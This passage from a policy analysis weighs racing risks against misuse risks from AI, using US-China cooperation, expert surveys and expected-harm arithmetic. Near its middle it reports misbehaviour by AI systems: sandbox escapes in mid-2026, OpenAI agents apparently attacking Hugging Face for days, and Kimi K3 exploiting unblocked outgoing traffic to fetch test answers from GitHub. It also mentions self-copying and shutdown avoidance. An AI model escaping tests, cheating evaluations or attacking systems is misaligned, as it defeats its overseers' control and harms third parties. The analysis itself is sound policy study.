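There is no sign that officials had a takeover in mind in June. If some people in AI safety welcomed the order for that reason, they were relying on a side effect that ended as soon as Anthropic satisfied the government about hacking.

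### Where the United States and China could cooperate

When the attacker is a terrorist group or a criminal gang, the United States and China have less reason to act as rivals. Either country may gain if the other falls behind in the race, but if China stops a terrorist group from making a virus, Americans are safer too.

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by members of an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security, which began in 2019. One of them, Kyle Chan, proposes that the two countries:

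- agree on common safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological requests, so that attackers can't simply switch to the other country's models;
- share information about people who have tried to misuse AI;
- set up an emergency hotline, in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look as if it came from the other.

The hotline should be the easiest, because neither country has to give up an advantage. It could also help if a company lost control of an AI system that then attacked computers in the other country. Sharing information is harder because it can reveal how a government spies on hackers. However, the two countries have cooperated to a limited extent on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

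Common safeguards would work for closed models but not for open-weight models, whose users can remove them. Preventing that would require limits on publishing weights, which would hurt China more because its companies lead in open-weight models. Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, wants cooperation to start small, deal with specific dangers and leave room for economic development. He prefers stronger institutions and technical safeguards to broad limits on the spread of AI. China might therefore help to catch terrorists but refuse the lasting restrictions that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

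Michael O'Hanlon, an American member, supports Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough. Nuclear plants are large and distinctive, whereas inspectors can't easily recognise a dangerous laboratory or computer. He thinks such efforts will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against each other.

This is a bigger obstacle for hacking than for biology. Both governments hack, and American officials suspect that China was behind some of the autumn's attacks. American policy on hacking also treats China as an opponent. Lutnick named Chinese military intelligence users in the June order, and Anthropic excluded Chinese companies from Glasswing even though criminals can use insecure Chinese routers to attack Americans.

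An engineered virus would threaten people in both the United States and China, and neither government could count on keeping it out. DNA synthesis screening is a promising place to start cooperating, because an attacker who can't order a sequence from an American supplier may try a Chinese one. Each country would benefit from the other's checks, and neither would have to slow its AI companies or reveal how advanced their models are.

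## What evidence would favour one view over the other

Governments can require DNA screening without deciding which danger is greater, but they need some view on that to decide sensibly how fast frontier AI should advance or who may publish model weights. Better evidence on four questions would help: whether developers take less care when rivals get close, who causes the first serious harms, what happens once a capability can be downloaded, and whether a lead lasts.

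### Whether safety effort falls when a lead narrows

If the safety claim is right, a developer will test less carefully as its rivals catch up. The misuse-timing view is compatible with either result, so looking for this pattern can strengthen or weaken the case against racing but can't show how dangerous misuse is.

Researchers would need to know when each model finished training, when staff began using it, when its safety tests finished and when customers got it. They would also need to know how far ahead the developer was at the time and how much computing power it used for safety. The outside auditors that companies accepted in the White House Accord could collect this information even if the companies won't publish it.

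Comparing how thoroughly developers with long and short leads test their models could be misleading, because a careless developer may move faster and so build a longer lead. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying surprise releases. If a rival unexpectedly releases an equally good model while a developer is halfway through its planned tests, the developer's own habits didn't cause the change in its lead. Researchers could then check whether the developer finished the tests.

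Testing time can be a misleading measure of how much companies are racing. Automated tests take fewer days without being less thorough, and delaying a release does not necessarily slow a company's development of its next model.

Anthropic's current policy offers a more direct test, because the company has promised to delay certain models while it has a significant lead. If it gets such a lead and doesn't delay them, competition will be a poor explanation for its haste.

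### Who causes the first serious harms

People who hold the safety claim expect the first serious harms to come from the leading developers' own systems, while those who hold the misuse-timing view expect them to come from outsiders using widely available models. To classify an incident, investigators must know who ran the model, whether that person intended harm, and who else could have used it.

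| What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model that only it has | The safety claim |
| A government attacks a rival with a model that only it has | The who-wins claim |
| Criminals use a model that anyone can download | The misuse-timing view |
| A company loses control of a model it downloaded | Neither view clearly |

The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the first row and the autumn attacks on banks and hospitals mostly in the third, but neither caused a catastrophe. The next large harm may not settle the question either. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that experts gave a median 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Forecasters most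 often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and an error at a power company, for example, could happen without a race or a malicious actor.

Frontier models will also tend to cause accidents first, even if they are no more dangerous than open-weight models, because they exist first. Suppose a leading model and an open-weight model each have a 10% chance of causing a serious accident in any month after gaining a certain capability, but the open-weight model gains it five months later. The leading model then has a 41% chance of causing an accident before the open-weight model has the capability, and about a 70% chance of causing the first accident overall. A fair comparison would count accidents per hour of use among models with the same capability.

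Several AI systems broke out of their test environments in July and August 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, ask whether the timing was a coincidence or a sign that models had crossed a shared capability threshold. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* links escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to setup mistakes by the same testing contractor, Irregular. Mistakes by a shared contractor could explain the cluster without any sudden change in the models, although they wouldn't explain why OpenAI's agents worked together for days to attack another company.

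Misuse by outsiders is harder to count than developers' accidents. A careful criminal's attack using an AI agent may look like the work of a skilled person, and a victim who finds traces of AI can't tell whether the attack would have happened without it. Criminals also don't publish incident reports, whereas AI companies sometimes do. Public records could therefore make developers' accidents seem more common, relative to misuse, than they are.

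### Whether closed models will give a warning

The last row of the table matters because many people assume that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading developers. They argue that dangerous behaviour will appear first in the most capable models, which are closed, so researchers would have months to study it and prepare before open-weight models caught up. If they are right, the availability lag protects against accidents as well as criminals.

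Daniel Kokotajlo has made a stronger version of this argument. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, quotes his reply to a reader who asked why *AI 2027* had left out open models. He said, without much confidence, that a minor lab might publish an equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028. But by then governments would have an "army of superintelligences" that could find a terrorist group using it or, failing that, limit the damage.

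The essay objects that this would require governments to watch most users of open models worldwide, which hardly any AI leader advocates and no country could do alone. It also argues that the dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are arriving before the superintelligences that are supposed to contain them.

Relying on a warning has more basic problems. Developers have to notice the dangerous behaviour, recognise how serious it is and tell other people, and OpenAI was slow even to notice the Hugging Face attack. Even a clear warning might not stop another developer from publishing its model's weights. And one company learning to control its own model doesn't protect anyone from a model that thousands of other people run, some of whom will take no precautions.

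Outsiders can also make an open-weight model more capable after its release by training it further, just as Z.ai did to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. A model that seemed harmless at release might therefore become dangerous later, when nobody can withdraw it.

Kimi K3 provided an early test of the argument. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported on 7 August that the model had got out of a test environment run by the American company Frontier Security. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in had given warning about two weeks earlier, on 21 July, when Kimi K3 was already public.

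But the two cases differed greatly in seriousness. According to Business Standard, Frontier Security had blocked incoming traffic to the environment but not outgoing traffic. Kimi K3 found this gap and used it to look up the test's answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it didn't break into anyone's systems. So mild misbehaviour appeared in an open-weight model almost at once, while the worst known case still involved closed models. A better measure of the warning time would be how many months pass before an open-weight model does something as serious as the Hugging Face attack without anyone asking it to.

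### Whether damage follows availability

If the misuse-timing view is right, damage from a capability should rise once anyone can download it, but less among people whose defences were ready. For exploit-building, the date to watch is August 2026. Researchers could compare organisations that had installed the relevant fixes by then with similar ones that hadn't, much as Mosk compared companies with and without Claude Mythos Preview.

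Researchers would have to separate attacks by method. The autumn attacks, for example, mostly relied on old weaknesses, so they don't show what happens when the ability to build exploits spreads. Attackers can also change targets. Suppose a prepared group and an unprepared group each suffer 100 attacks a year, and attackers then move 50 of them from the first group to the second. The prepared group now suffers 50 attacks and the unprepared group 150, which makes the defences look very effective, but the total is still 200.

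National statistics are too crude for this test. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The next table compares its experts' median forecasts with losses projected at that growth rate.

| Reported losses | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $46 billion |
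| Forecast if AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth continues at the 2022–2025 rate | $27 billion | $87 billion |

Losses could therefore triple by 2031 without growing faster than they did before exploit-building models were available. Many of the forecasters also expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes, to drive the increase. Such fraud doesn't depend on the capabilities Anthropic kept from the public.

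### Whether a lead turns into lasting power

Who wins the race matters most if the first developer or state can keep its advantage, either by staying so far ahead that rivals never match the model that provided it or by holding on to the advantage after they do. If capabilities spread and the advantage fades each time, the case for worrying about who gets there first becomes much weaker.

Leads in AI have been short so far, but the claim that it matters who wins the race is mostly about what happens once AI can do most AI research. The most relevant evidence is therefore whether leads get longer as AI takes over more of that work. Researchers would have to compare the companies' internal models, because a widening gap might not show up in public releases. Military gains will be even harder to see, since a government that can track submarines won't announce it.

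Political change is easier to observe but hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress was rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. When they did not assume rapid progress, the experts expected little change. Those who feared more backsliding pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

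But a ruler doesn't need the best model for this. The February essay says that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. If democracies fail because their leaders use models that anyone can download, the cause is the spread of AI, not a lead in it. Evidence for the who-wins claim would be a ruler who took or kept power with systems that opponents and other countries couldn't get.

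### What fast progress and quiet years can hide

Rapid AI progress makes both dangers worse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause, by 2050, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answer was 1% if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. In a year of rapid progress, developers may rush their tests while criminals get better models, so both kinds of incident rise together and supporters of either view can cite that year as evidence. Comparisons within a single year, such as between developers with and without close rivals, avoid some of this problem.

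Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose one person thinks racing causes a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and another thinks the chance is 0.2%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% if the first person is right and 98% if the second is. Someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right would still give the first person a 45% chance after such a decade.

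The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. One of the questions that best explained their disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would make loss of control more plausible, but it wouldn't show whether the greater risk came from a developer rushing to be first or from someone running a downloaded model.

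### How experts compare the dangers

With so little decisive evidence, expert opinion carries some weight, but surveys differ in their respondents and questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports the views of 64 experts on threats to Australia. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security professionals, most of whom had worked for the US government. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a private summit in February 2026. Karanam, of University College London, describes a much larger survey of AI researchers.

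| Who answered | What they were asked | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 272 AI experts | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safety measures | 21% | About 17% | 18% |
| 64 experts on AI and governance | Chance of more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs within five years | 40–50% | 10–20% | Not included |
| 111 national security professionals | Top three threats to US national security | 72% | 39% | Not reported |
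| 59 AI safety leaders | Whether to spend less (−2) or more (+2) on it | Not reported | −0.14 | +0.78 |
| Over 4,000 AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 11% "malicious use", 10% "misuse" | 3% | Not reported |

Misuse has a higher figure than loss of control wherever the table gives both, but the gap is sometimes small and the categories don't match the two views neatly. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 25% for concentrated power, so the experts didn't clearly rank one above the other. They also rated competition between developers as a separate risk, with a 17% chance of catastrophe, but competition is a cause, and the resulting harm might be an accident, a war or a cyberattack.

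The threshold for a catastrophe in that study was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or some equally grave harm to society, so a very expensive cyberattack would count as much as human extinction. This favours likely dangers over enormous ones. The Australian threshold was far lower, which may be why access to dangerous capabilities got a much higher probability than loss of control.

The national security professionals' 72% covers "adversarial misuse", which includes misuse by hostile states. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say respondents were specifically worried about adversaries' AI eroding American technological superiority, which is closer to the race view. The 39% covers people gradually handing decisions to AI, not a system escaping. When asked directly, the same respondents gave a median 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The survey closed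 on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so their answers might be different now.

The AI safety leaders were asked where extra money should go, not how large they thought each danger was. Most wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, and some said they had favoured neglected problems. Commenters on the survey complained that the organisers had invited people with similar opinions and given them essays to read about using AI to seize power. One commenter added that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others voted for more of everything. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on loss of control, and the others leaned towards spending less.

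Open-ended survey questions produce a different bias, because the answers show what people think about most, which needn't be what they would consider most harmful if they had to estimate the harm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the University College London survey that most researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but a researcher who named misinformation as the biggest worry might still give a takeover a 5% chance.

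Which danger ranks higher can depend on how each is defined. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an older paper, counted deliberate misuse of AI as "misuse" unless it happened in a war that AI developments had caused. If a race led to a war and one side released an AI-designed virus, the survey would have counted the deaths under war. Its respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

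### What an extra month is worth

To choose between policies, people most need to know how much harm an extra month of lead or of availability lag would prevent, but none of these surveys included that question. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer would depend on.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a hurried developer loses control of its AI and a 1% chance that the winner of the race seizes lasting power, and that each outcome would be as bad as 500 million deaths. Suppose also that, in the four years before defences are ready, there is a 10% chance that malicious actors cause an epidemic that kills 50 million people. The expected harm is then the equivalent of 15 million deaths from the race (10 million from loss of control and 5 million from the seizure of power) and 5 million deaths from misuse.

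The race seems three times as dangerous as misuse, but that ranking reverses if both of the race's probabilities are half as high and the epidemic is twice as deadly. The race would then cause 7.5 million expected deaths and misuse 10 million. Errors of that size are easy to make. When forecasters estimated the chance of a major outbreak, even the middle half of their answers covered a 200-fold range.

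If the epidemic risk is spread evenly over the 48 months, each month of exposure adds about 0.21 percentage points, so an extra month of lag prevents about 104,000 expected deaths, provided defenders keep working. For the lead, suppose a full month of extra testing cuts the chance of losing control from 2% to 1.95%.

| The extra month | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Lag, and defenders keep working | 104,000 |
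| Lag, but defenders put off their work by a month | 0 |
| Lead, and the leader spends all of it on testing | 250,000 |
| Lead, but the leader spends only a fifth of it on testing | 50,000 |
| Lead, all spent on testing, but the chance of a seizure of power rises from 1% to 1.06% | −50,000 |

With the original probabilities, someone could think the race is three times as dangerous as misuse and still prefer an extra month of lag, because they expect the leader to spend most of it building its next model. Someone who fears a seizure of power might not want the leader to have that month.

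Records of how developers used their past leads would help resolve this disagreement, because they would show how much of an extra month's lead goes into testing. Records from hospitals, utilities and software companies would also help, by showing how much of the time before a capability spread they used to prepare for it. Better estimates of the total danger would help less and wouldn't settle it.
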